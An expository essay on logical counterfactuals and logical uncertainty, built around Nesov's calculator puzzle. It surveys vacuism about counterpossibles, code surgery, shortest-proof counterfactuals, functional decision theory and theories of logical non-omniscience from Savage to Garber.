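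You still can't hold all the unaffected facts fixed while varying a choice that they determine. To solve this, Kment evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and Suzie loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1, so she should take Bet 2.

The rule has a surprising consequence in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a transparent box with $1,000 as well. Suppose you think it equally likely that the million is there or not. Under Kment's rule, the two options are worth:

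| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You are sure that unaffected facts determine your choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| You are sure that they don't | $500,000 | $501,000 |

You should take both boxes if you think the past made your choice 99.99% likely without determining it, but only one if you are sure that it determined your choice. The values of the options change all at once when you become sure. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because the probability that the million is there, given that an option is compatible with the unaffected facts, changes just as abruptly. That explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible can object to using that probability for the same reason.

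Other causal decision theorists may be unwilling to accept this. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes pressure on them to affirm a deterministic theory they are confident of and also to take both boxes, though many existing decision theories can't recommend both choices. James Joyce responds that you have no real choice if the past and the laws determine what you do, so you should deliberate as though they don't. Kment replies with a case in which you are almost sure that determinism is true and must choose whether to bet on it or against it. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, you should bet against determinism to win the dollar, which seems clearly wrong.

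Kment's rule is about decisions, but you can also apply it to a supposed display. The answer depends on where the calculator's errors come from. If chance enters only when the display lights up, "odd" was compatible with Q's parity and with everything about the machine beforehand. So you can hold Q fixed with your present 99% confidence in Even, and Omega should write "even".

If the calculator's earlier state determined whether it would make an error, then Q and that state together determine the display, much as the laws and the past determine Suzie's bet. Assuming that "odd" was compatible with Q and that state means assuming that the calculator was always going to show "odd". Once you have seen "even", you give that a probability of zero, so the rule gives no answer unless you return to your prior probabilities. Given those priors, Odd is 99% likely if the display shows "odd", so Omega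 should write "odd". Nesov stipulates only that the errors are random. An earlier state could still determine them, since errors determined that way can look random to anyone who can't see the state.

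## What it means to suppose that an arithmetic fact were different

You never have to imagine false arithmetic if you hold Q fixed, but you may have to if each branch can have its own Q, because when Q's parity differs between two branches, the arithmetic in at least one of them is false. Suppose Q is 17 × 24, which is 408. In a branch where Q is odd, 17 × 24 equals some other number, and it isn't obvious what else changes. Seventeen rows of 24 tiles might still contain 408 tiles, or they might contain 409. Other calculators might still show "even", or they might show "odd" to match the new result.

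"If 17 × 24 were odd, other calculators would show 'odd'" is a counterpossible, because its "if" part could not have been true. Before asking how to work out which counterpossibles are true, we should ask whether any are false.

### Whether every counterpossible is true

On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. There are no possible worlds where 17 × 24 is odd, so any counterfactual that begins "If 17 × 24 were odd" is true, however it ends. Philosophers call this vacuous truth. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with an impossible "if" part, are true in this way.

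Lewis also had an argument for part of this that doesn't mention worlds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A contradiction logically implies every statement.
2. If a contradiction were true, it would be true.
3. If something would be true, so would anything that follows from it logically.
4. So if a contradiction were true, every statement would be.

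This argument covers only contradictions, but Williamson has a similar one for impossibilities in general. If one claim could not be true without another being true, then if the first were true, the second would be too. An impossible claim can't be true at all, so it can't be true while some other claim is false. Therefore, if it were true, every other claim would be true as well.

Vacuism makes counterpossibles useless for instructing Omega. If Q is Even, then under vacuism "if Q were Odd, the right answer would be 'odd'" and "if Q were Odd, the right answer would be 'even'" are both true. A vacuist therefore has to answer Omega without supposing that Q has the other parity.

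Many people find vacuism hard to believe because of examples like this one from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. It is impossible to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. Thomas Hobbes thought he had done it. It seems plainly false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.

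Williamson replies that people judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. He compares "Every golden mountain is a valley", which also sounds false, but which logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains to be counterexamples. He also warns against confusing truth with usefulness. On his view, it is true that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have used this conditional to shorten his proof, because he would first have had to establish it.

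Another of Williamson's arguments raises a problem for varying Q. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so supposing that Hesperus explodes is the same as supposing that Phosphorus does. If arithmetic works the same way, supposing that 17 × 24 is odd is the same as supposing that 408 is odd. We can easily imagine getting the multiplication wrong, but it is much harder to imagine 408 being odd. Someone who accepts the first supposition and rejects the second has to say that the description of the number matters. Williamson thinks descriptions matter to what people believe, but not to what would have happened.

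### Reasoning about things that can't be true

In *Impossible Worlds*, Nolan (1997) argues that people can't do without substantive reasoning about impossibilities. He doesn't base this argument on proofs by contradiction, where a mathematician assumes something false to refute it. He thinks a good proof of this kind differs from a bad one because its steps are obviously valid, and a vacuist can accept that.

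Nolan's better examples are disagreements about mathematics. Some set theorists accept the axiom of choice and others reject it. Nolan believes in proper classes (collections too large to be sets), and many people don't. If mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side in each dispute believes something that could not have been true. Yet both sides are good at working out what would follow if their opponents were right. Perhaps both systems correctly describe different objects, but then each side is still wrong to call the other's axioms false.

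Nolan therefore adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. A counterpossible is then true or false depending on what happens in the closest impossible worlds where its "if" part holds. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) describes his proposal that any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. This ordering leaves the logic of ordinary counterfactuals unchanged.

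In Nesov's puzzle, the display could have shown "odd", so by Nolan's condition the closest worlds where it does are possible ones, and Q keeps its actual parity there. Even if you accept impossible worlds, you never reach one by supposing that the display was different. To let Q have a different parity in the "odd" branch, you have to reject Nolan's condition or stop using closeness. Nesov did the latter when he treated a branch as every history that fits a description, including histories with false arithmetic.

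*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* also criticizes earlier work for doing too little to model how impossible worlds differ from one another. Those differences matter here because knowing that a world where 17 × 24 is 409 is further away than every possible world doesn't tell you whether its calculators have changed too.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives a case where mathematics itself supplies the missing order. It concerns three problems that no algorithm can solve:

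- The validity problem is to decide which sentences of standard logic are logically valid.
- The halting problem is to decide whether a computer will eventually stop when given a certain input.
- The problem of arithmetical truth is to decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

To compare problems that no algorithm can solve, mathematicians imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question about one of them. A machine with an oracle for validity could solve the halting problem, but it could not decide arithmetical truth. So it seems true that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, one could solve the halting problem, but false that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, one could decide arithmetical truth. Vacuism makes both conditionals true. Jenny thinks this would leave an established branch of mathematics without a subject, and that philosophers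 should be humble enough to give up vacuism instead.

A vacuist could say that mathematicians are really talking about something possible, such as a machine that takes one minute for its first step and half as long for each step after that, and so finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes. Jenny shows that this reading gives wrong results, because there are pairs of problems where solving either one would not help with the other, but if the laws of nature allowed such a machine to solve one, they would presumably allow it to solve the other.

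A better candidate is for the vacuist to say that an algorithm would solve the halting problem if somebody gave it complete information about validity. Jenny accepts that this gets the right answers, but he objects that textbooks introduce the subject with counterpossibles, such as Martin Davis's question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?", and that readers depend on these to understand what the precise definitions are about. His case therefore depends on how people learn the subject, which is weaker support than the mathematics would provide. *The counterpossibles of science* makes the related point that only actual scientific practice deserves this kind of deference, so it matters whether scientists themselves assert and deny counterpossibles or philosophers attribute them to scientists.

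Even if Jenny is right, his method doesn't carry over to Q. His "worlds" differ in which problems algorithms can solve, and computability theory determines which are closest. Every sum has its usual result in all of them, and no comparable theory ranks false sums. He also leaves counterpossibles that begin with an outright contradiction vacuously true.

### Changing one sum and limiting the damage

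According to *Against Vacuism*, people arrive at vacuism because they fail to drop background assumptions that conflict with what they are supposing, although they drop such assumptions easily in everyday cases. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) work out what dropping them would involve in arithmetic.

They find three steps in every theory of counterfactuals. You choose some facts to hold fixed, change the fact you are interested in (they call this "twiddling"), and follow the consequences through the facts you left free. The danger in arithmetic is holding too much fixed. If 5 + 7 were 13 and we still held fixed that it is 12, then 12 would be 13. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1. Any number times 0 is 0, so any number times 1 would also be 0, and all numbers would be equal.

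Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should not go on using the fact that it is 12. Baron and colleagues compare this mistake to one about John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. Someone might argue that if John had worn his blue jacket, blue would be green, because the jacket he wore was green. This argument wrongly keeps the fact that he wore green while supposing that he wore blue.

Baron and colleagues take their main example from biology. Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 years and others of 17. One explanation is that both numbers are prime, so the cicadas rarely emerge at the same time as predators with shorter cycles. Baron and colleagues want it to be true that if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles.

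If we suppose that 2 × 6 were 13 and keep the rest of arithmetic, we get a contradiction, because 2 × 6 would be both 12 and 13. One proposed remedy is to hold fixed as much of arithmetic as possible and give up a little more each time a contradiction results. The result is a function called multiplication*, which is the same as multiplication except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13. This function is consistent because a function can be defined to have any outputs.

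A drawback of this change is that multiplication is no longer repeated addition in one case. Five twos are still 10, and adding another two makes 12, but multiplication* gives 13 for six twos. Baron and colleagues accept that there may be further contradictions, but they deal only with those that affect the question. They point out that people who imagine that somebody didn't throw a rock likewise don't ask what stopped the arm.

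Holding fixed the correspondence between numbers and lengths of time in years lets the altered arithmetic make a difference to the cicadas. If 13 had the factors 2 and 6, a period of 13 years would divide into six two-year periods, so a 13-year cicada would meet predators with two-year cycles and lose its advantage. The method also correctly implies that some changes to arithmetic would leave 13 the best cycle length. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse than it is now. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, nothing would change, because the ecological constraints rule out predators with such long cycles.

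But they can't hold every such correspondence fixed. Numbers also appear in the laws of physics, and if the change turned the inverse square law into an inverse cube law, there would be no galaxies or cicadas. So they keep the link between numbers and years and let the others fail. They assume that the sentences about cicadas have the truth values they want and work out what you would have to hold fixed to get them, without justifying that choice.

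The same choice comes up if each branch has its own Q. Keeping the link between that Q and the calculator gives the earlier answer of 99% Odd, and breaking it gives 50%. The method shows how a branch can contain a false sum and still be coherent, but it doesn't determine which answer to use.

Some people object that if you suppose that a prime number such as 17 is composite, you are only imagining that the word "17" refers to something else. Baron and colleagues reply with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote. People could ask what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions was impossible, but both were about the hypothesis, not its name.

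### Replacing a line of code

Vacuism concerns what counterfactual sentences mean, so a decision theorist could accept it and still define a procedure that serves the same purpose as supposing that a false sum is true. Nesov proposed one in September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. He replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with the parity of a digit of pi. Omega then has to work out what you would do if the digit had the other parity.

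Suppose that your whole strategy is this line of code, in which Pi(n) computes the nth digit of pi:

```
if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");
```

Let n be 10,001. That digit is 5, so the program hands over $100. Omega wants to know what it would do if the digit were even, and running it as it stands can't show that. So Omega performs surgery, replacing the test with the value it would have had:

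```
if(false) then Give("$100");
```

A reader asked what would happen with a program that pays if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that surgery doesn't introduce contradictions. The program therefore keeps the money. Omega replaces Pi(10000) in the code with 7, rather than making Pi(10000), which is 8, evaluate to 7. The result is a different but valid program.

The procedure is clear when the digit enters the program in one place, but Nesov recognised that it might not. With a coin, the program has an explicit input to change, but a program could compute the digit in obscure machine code where no single expression stands for it. He thought the meaning of the problem would indicate what to alter. If a program computes the digit twice by different methods, you would have to find and replace both, or the altered program could detect that its results disagree.

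One reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. In ordinary long multiplication, the answer would be 38, because you would write 8 instead of 9 and then put 1 × 3 = 3 in front. But the reader pointed out that you might be multiplying in binary, where 13 is 1101 and 3 is 11. You would then add 1101 to 11010 and get 100111, which is 39. You never look up 3 × 3, so changing it has no effect. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?" He thinks a fact can be changed only as part of a particular system that uses it, so the answer may differ between systems.

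### If 0 were odd

Wei Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega's bet were about the parity of "the 10000th positive integer", of the smallest non-negative integer, or of 0. If Nesov would not pay, he needs to explain what is special about a digit of pi. If he would, he needs a way to compute what happens in a world where 0 is odd.

On further thought, Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. Omega's answer must be more or less arbitrary and depends on how somebody programmed it. If you knew Omega's code and the prize were large enough, you would rewrite your own code to make Omega compute the answer you wanted. Dai inferred that if such problems count, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent, meaning none would always leave itself unchanged.

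He made an exception for cases where Omega asks what you would do if somebody *told* you the digit was odd. That question has an objective answer, which Omega can find by running your program with that message as its input.

The calculator puzzle falls under this exception. Omega has to predict what you would command after seeing "even", which is an input. You could see it whatever Q is, so Omega doesn't need to make you believe a false sum. Dai's objection therefore applies to someone who wants to know what else is true in a branch where Q has the wrong parity, not to the calculator puzzle.

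Nesov replied to Dai that facts differ in how widely a mind uses them. The effects of a coin toss are easy to trace. A digit of pi is one step harder, but most of what you know doesn't depend on it. The fact that 1 is odd is involved in so much else that changing it would be difficult, and the result would not be intuitively obvious. Nesov saw this as a difference of degree and thought the same operation should work in principle no matter how widely a fact is used.

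This test improves on lukstafi's suggestion about facts that are easy to compute. The parity of 48,611 × 7,907 is easy to work out, since both numbers are odd, but hardly anything else you believe depends on it, so you could change it with little disruption. Nesov's reply explains why it feels worse to suppose that 0 is odd, but doesn't remove the arbitrariness that Dai complained of. The more places a fact is used, the more choices Omega's programmer has to make about which of them to change.

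Dai also suggested that you don't need to suppose any false arithmetic. If Omega predicts you by running an altered copy of your code, you might be the copy. When the test says the digit is odd, either it is odd, or it is even and somebody has tampered with the test. You can't tell which, so you should act as though you don't know the parity, even if you believe that the digit could not have been different. Nesov replied that he would now describe the case differently, saying that you may know your own code perfectly well and still not know what it will do, and that you decide by reasoning with hypotheses about what it will do.

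### Letting the shortest proof decide

Surgery requires someone to find the right line of code. In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong proposed a rule that avoids this. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi is even, and we add to the standard axioms of arithmetic the false axiom that it is odd. The combined axioms are inconsistent, so they prove every statement, but some of the proofs are much shorter than others. If there is a short proof from them that you will take some action, and the standard axioms have only a very long proof that the digit is even, then under the rule you take that action in the counterfactual where the digit is odd.

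The rule never gives two answers. If there were short proofs of two incompatible actions, you could combine them into a short proof of a contradiction. That would give a short proof that the digit is even, and by assumption there isn't one. The false axiom also affects every calculator, wherever it is, so nobody has to choose which devices to alter.

The rule gives the same result as surgery for Nesov's line of code. If we add the axiom that the digit is even, we can prove in two or three steps that the program keeps its $100, without having to calculate the digit.

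The rule can fail to give an answer when a digit is easy to prove. Say it takes 1,000 lines to prove that Q is Even and 5,000 lines to work out how you would respond if it were Odd. You would then be able to prove a contradiction long before you reached the response. This could well happen in Nesov's story, because an old calculator works out Q quickly, and a record of its working could be turned into a proof of similar length. For "0 is odd" the contradiction is immediate, so the rule gives no answer. That is arguably a better response to Dai than an arbitrary answer, but it means that you can suppose the same digit to be different for a simple question and not for a complicated one. The commenter said that the definition failed in edge cases, and wasn't convinced that this whole approach was right.

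*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends this idea by contrasting natural proofs with spurious ones. Imagine a program that can take $5 or $10 and in fact takes $10. A natural proof that taking $5 would earn it $5 is based on the payoffs of the options. A spurious proof starts by simulating the program to show that it doesn't take $5. It then follows that if the program took $5, it would earn nothing, or a million dollars, or any other amount, because a false statement implies every statement. A program that relied on spurious proofs could reject a good option because of a proof that works only because the program rejects that option.

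Natural proofs tend to be shorter because they don't simulate the whole program. The workshop's method uses this by generating proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and discarding the invalid ones. To find what would follow from an action, you look at the remaining proofs that start from it and end with a payoff. The probability of each payoff is its share of those proofs.

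Suppose a particular proof of n symbols has a probability proportional to 1/2^n. If the natural proof has 20 symbols and a single spurious proof has 30, the natural one is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. Its payoff gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. But if there are also nine spurious proofs of 20 symbols, each ending in a different payoff, the natural proof's payoff gets only about 10%.

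The method also works if you add a false axiom about a digit of pi. But you can then prove things through the contradiction, and these proofs can be shorter than the natural ones, especially if the digit is easy to compute. For an agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, an example mentioned in the notes, there may be no natural proofs that are shorter. Proof length also depends on the axioms you start from. Adding the parity of Q as an axiom doesn't change what you can prove, since it is already a theorem, but it makes the proof of the contradiction much shorter.

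### Forgetting what follows from a decision

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, points out that it is inconsistent to suppose that a function gives b when it really gives a, and describes two ways around this. You can draw conclusions from the false statement while blocking the bad ones, as the shortest-proof rule does, or you can replace the function with a similar one that does give b, as Nesov's surgery does. Chris_Leong leaves open what "similar" should mean. He prefers to erase some of what you know until more than one possibility is consistent with the rest. Erasing your knowledge of Q's parity would let you consider both Even and Odd without adding a false sum to your beliefs, but you would still have to decide what else to erase.

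Forgetting is also central to *Operationalizing FDT*, which tries to make functional decision theory more precise. It starts with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which you are stranded in the desert and a driver who is very good at predicting people will rescue you only if you will pay once you reach town. Rescue is worth 1,000 to you and paying costs 1. In a diagram that includes logical facts, an arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town". Setting "my algorithm pays" to "yes" gives 1,000 − 1 = 999, and setting it to "no" gives 0, so you should pay.

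The difficulty is that you make the decision when you are already in town. In an ordinary causal diagram, anything downstream of your action lies in the future, so you can't have observed it yet. In a logical diagram you can. If you keep the knowledge that you are in town, paying only loses you 1. The author therefore defines a logical do-operator, named after Pearl's, by answering two questions. Do you cut the links coming into the node you set? And do you forget what you know about the nodes downstream of it? The four combinations treat the hitchhiker as follows, if you have made no earlier commitment:

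| | Keep downstream knowledge | Forget downstream knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | doesn't pay | pays |
| Leave incoming links | doesn't pay | pays |

Leaving the links and keeping the knowledge is ordinary evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. In the hitchhiker case, forgetting makes you pay, so that case can't settle whether to cut the links. The author therefore uses a stranger one, in which you find a proof early in life that exactly one of two things is true: you will die soon, or you will set fire to $10. Burning the money does nothing to keep you alive. If you forget, you keep the $10 when the links are cut and burn it when they are left. The author provisionally cuts them, but is very uncertain which is right and questions whether anyone could ever be in this situation.

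The operator is meant for decisions, but you can also apply it to the calculator's display. To set the display to "odd", you have to give up the reading "even", which was your only evidence about Q. You then get the same two possible answers as when you treat Q as separate in each branch. The answer is 50% if you cut the link from Q to the display and 99% Odd if you don't. You can't get 99% Even, because that depends on the reading you gave up.

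All this assumes that you have a diagram. The author thinks that some logical facts really do cause others. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the fact that your algorithm takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in, and not the other way round. There are three proposals for defining this kind of causation:

- Use a model that gives joint probabilities to logical facts, and draw the arrows to fit the pattern of which facts are independent of which others. This works only for facts you don't already know, so you need some way to forget them.
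- Use a logical inductor, a process that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements, and go back to a time when it was still unsure.
- Treat two facts as linked if their shortest proofs, or the best informal arguments for them, have structure in common. You can do this even when you know both facts.

None of these is complete. The author has no specific proposal for how to forget a logical fact while remembering how it bears on others, and hasn't checked whether shared proofs would give diagrams that look right. Different diagrams can also fit the same probabilities, although the author expects real cases to be rich enough to rule out most of them.

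The author recommends starting with an intuitive guess at how the logical facts cause one another, then testing the guess against the pattern of independence and revising it until the two match. The author says that a proper formal version would not need the guess. The theory also has to distinguish reasoning internally from consulting an external calculator, a distinction the author calls arbitrary and ugly.

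It is easy to guess which of Q and the display depends on the other, because nobody thinks that a calculator's display determines a sum. The guess is harder for two arithmetic facts. The parity of either Q or Q + 1 settles the parity of the other. Their proofs have almost everything in common, which shows that the two facts are linked but not which depends on the other. If the parity of Q + 1 depends on that of Q, then supposing that Q is odd makes Q + 1 even. If the dependence goes the other way, you cut the link when you suppose that Q is odd, and Q + 1 stays odd as well.

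## Probabilities for facts that could be calculated

Every answer to Omega so far has started by giving Even and Odd a probability of 0.5 each. The standard rules of probability allow this for a coin but not for Q.

### Why the rules exclude 50%

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the standard rules. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules for mathematical statements:

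- A trivially true statement, such as "Q is Even or Q is not Even", has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- The probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Suppose Q is in fact Even. "Q is Even" is then a theorem of arithmetic. Given the axioms, all theorems are equivalent to one another and to the trivial truths, so "Q is Even" must have probability 1. A coherent person who accepts the axioms is therefore logically omniscient, meaning certain of everything that follows from them. That person's version of the calculator table, if Q is Even, is:

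| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is Even | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Q is Odd | 0 | 0 |

This person can learn nothing about Q from the display. They would tell Omega to write "even" and be right on every sheet, so Nesov's puzzle arises only for people who do not fully satisfy the rules.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same conclusion with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. Coherence requires you to be at least as sure of B as of A whenever A implies B, so you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

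The usual argument for coherence is about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If Q is Even and you sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Q is Even, you lose 50 cents in every possible world. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that you don't know to make a Dutch book against you.

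A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can also take your money for certain, but nobody calls you irrational for that. The supposed difference is that the coin could have landed the other way, and then the bookmaker would have lost. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on which worlds count as possible. Someone who thinks that looking and calculating differ only in degree has reason to ask why a world where the coin landed the other way counts as possible but a world where Q has a different truth value doesn't.

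Another argument against 50% is that a false statement implies everything. An example from LessWrong is a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. One of the two parities is false, so it implies that you will win $1 billion. If you give that parity a probability of 50%, the bet seems to be worth at least $500 million, which is absurd. But to derive the billion dollars from the false parity, you would first need to prove that it was false, and then you would no longer give it 50%. The argument shows that you can't combine a probability of 50% with perfect knowledge of what follows from what.

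The statistician Leonard Savage thought the rules were too demanding here. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

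### Treating a calculation as an observation

If computing is a kind of observing, there is an obvious way to handle Savage's digit. You treat "my calculation returned 8" as evidence, just like a reading on an instrument. Say the bet is on the 10,000th decimal of pi, and you start with a probability of 0.1 for each digit from 0 to 9. Your method returns the right digit 99% of the time, and its errors fall equally on the nine wrong digits, so each wrong digit comes up with probability 0.01/9. It returns 8:

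Digit is 8: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099
Digit is something else: 0.9 × 0.01/9 = 0.001
P(8 | the calculation returned 8) = 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.001) = 0.99

Each of the other digits, including 7, ends up with about 0.0011.

This also lets us put a dollar value on thinking. If naming the digit correctly wins $10, guessing wins $1 on average and calculating wins $9.90, so calculating is worthwhile if it costs less than $8.90. A coherent person would pay nothing for the calculation, because they would already know the digit.

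However, the sum gives weight to things that can't happen. The 10,000th decimal of pi is 8 in every possible world, so the method's chance of returning 8 "if the digit is 7" is conditional on an impossibility, and the standard definition of conditional probability requires dividing by zero. With the coin scanner, you could set the coin to tails and count how often the scanner shows "heads", but you can't set a digit of pi to 7. You can test the method on other digits that are 7 and assume it would behave the same way here, which is sensible but treats this digit as a random member of a group.

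The impossible cases also affect what you expect from the machine. If you know the program and are sure it will run correctly, its output follows from what you know, so coherence requires you to predict 8 before the program runs. A probability of 0.1 is therefore as incoherent for the machine's output as it is for the digit of pi.

For a single branch, you might accept all this as a useful fiction. Nesov's puzzle needs more, because it concerns Q's parity both here and in the branch where the display showed "odd". Before any display, the people who share Q and the people who separate it would fill in the joint probabilities differently:

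| | One shared Q | A separate Q in each branch |
|---|---|---|
| Even here, Even there | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Even here, Odd there | 0 | 0.25 |
| Odd here, Even there | 0 | 0.25 |
| Odd here, Odd there | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both columns give Even a probability of 0.5 in each branch, so a theory that only justifies the 0.5 isn't enough to choose between them. The theory would also have to determine how the two displays relate to the two parities.

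### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the next article of the same issue. He proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible for a particular person, meaning roughly whatever that person doesn't yet know to be false. If you know some premises but haven't yet drawn a conclusion from them, it is still possible for you that the conclusion is false. A bet then shows you to be irrational only if you would lose in every case you haven't ruled out. Selling the ticket on Q for 50 cents passes this test, because you haven't ruled out that Q is Odd, and in that case you would keep the 50 cents.

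This fits lukstafi's continuum well. Looking at a coin and working out a sum both rule out possibilities, and Laplace's demon has only one possibility left.

The list depends on how much the person has thought, which is a problem because someone who never thinks rules almost nothing out and can hardly ever be incoherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what would then remain of the distinction between coherent and incoherent beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals relax the rules only until somebody proves the implication, and leave open what probabilities to use before that. Hacking's test, for example, permits 3% for Q as well as 50%.

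Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking's idea. He gives rules for what a logically ignorant person should believe at a given time and how they should revise those beliefs after learning a logical fact. He also explains when logical ignorance is irrational, which is needed to answer the objection about the person who never thinks. Savage's prize suggests that such an account has to reflect that guessing the digit is hard to excuse if calculating it would cost ten cents, but easy to excuse if it would cost $50.

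How you treat the two branches depends on whether you have ruled out "Even here, Odd there". If you accept that a formula has the same value in every branch, you ruled it out as soon as you thought about it, without knowing Q's parity, and you should use the column for one shared Q. If you think that arithmetic can differ between branches, you haven't ruled it out. Hacking's approach can represent either person, but it gives neither a reason to change their mind. Also, once you see "even", you have ruled out that your display shows "odd", so the branch Omega asks about is no longer on your list, and you have to go back to an earlier list to find it.

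### Learning that one thing implies another

Einstein argued for general relativity partly because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But updating on evidence you are already certain of changes nothing, so it seems that old evidence could never support a new theory. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber answers that Einstein became more confident by learning that his theory implied the evidence, something a logically omniscient person would have known from the start.

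Garber's more general complaint, which lukstafi could also have made, was that it is absurd to treat logical and empirical ignorance so differently. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber considered two ways to model learning that A implies B. One is to set the probability of B given A to 1 and adjust everything else until it is coherent. But there are many ways to adjust, and they can raise, lower or preserve the probability of A. This approach also doesn't help with Mercury's orbit, because if B is already certain, its probability given A is already 1. Garber preferred to treat "A implies B" as a statement with its own probability and update on it by the ordinary rule, so that you learn logical facts the same way you learn empirical ones.

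To allow such probabilities, he gave up the idea of one ideal language for all of science and compared probability theory to a "hand-held calculator". You enter only the sentences that matter to the problem and treat each as a unit with no internal structure. The possible worlds are then all the ways of marking these units true or false, including some that are logically impossible. Coherence requires only that your bets wouldn't lose in every one of these worlds.

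Garber added one restriction so that "implies" would mean something. Any case where A is true, A implies B, and B is false must have zero probability. He proved that you can obey this restriction and still be uncertain about almost every implication. In his numerical example, the evidence is certain, the theory and the implication each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both hold is 0.3. Learning the implication raises the theory's probability to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

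The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, gives a mathematical example. You have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and are 50% sure it is right. A friend tells you that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is set to zero. A right formula would certainly do this, and Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that yours is wrong and does it anyway. Your confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. You already knew the area of a ring, so your friend told you something new only about your formula.

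Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that the classical theory can solve the problem of old evidence and approaches like Garber's can't. If he is right, the main motive for Garber's approach is gone, but we still need to explain Savage's digit.

Garber's method makes the original calculator table legitimate. It treats "Q is Even" and "the display shows 'even'" as separate units, so the table's four probabilities are coherent. But this works only while "Q is Even" stays a unit. Suppose Q is 17 × 24, and you replace "Q is Odd" with "17 is odd and 24 is odd", which is the condition for the product to be odd. Anyone who is sure that 24 is even must then give Odd a probability of 0. A longer formula would take more sentences to replace, but the 50% would disappear in the same way once you had entered enough of them. So the facts you may be unsure of depend on how finely you describe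 the problem.

Standard Bayesian models assume that a person can instantly access everything they know. Schwarz (2026) would like to drop that assumption without adding others, such as that people store information as sentences. He doesn't think it's obvious that this can work, because the facts about what people can access may follow no simple pattern at the level these models describe.

With two branches, you can enter "Q is Even here" and "Q is Even there" as two units under Garber's rules, or a single "Q is Even" for both. If you enter two, you could ban mismatches between them, much as Garber banned cases where an implication fails. His ban is easy to accept because it is part of what "implies" means. A ban on mismatches is part of what "the same formula" means only if formulas can't change value between branches, which is the point in dispute. So you have to supply the joint probabilities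 yourself.

### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues don't think loosening the rules is enough. Your ignorance of mathematics may not fit Garber's pattern, since you can also fail to notice that a long combination of "and", "or" and "not" is trivially true. They also complain that neither Hacking nor Garber explains how someone with these modified probabilities should make decisions. Their own proposal, which they had also set out in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012), keeps the strict rules. They count someone who gives Q a probability of 50% as incoherent, and think the useful question is how incoherent that person is.

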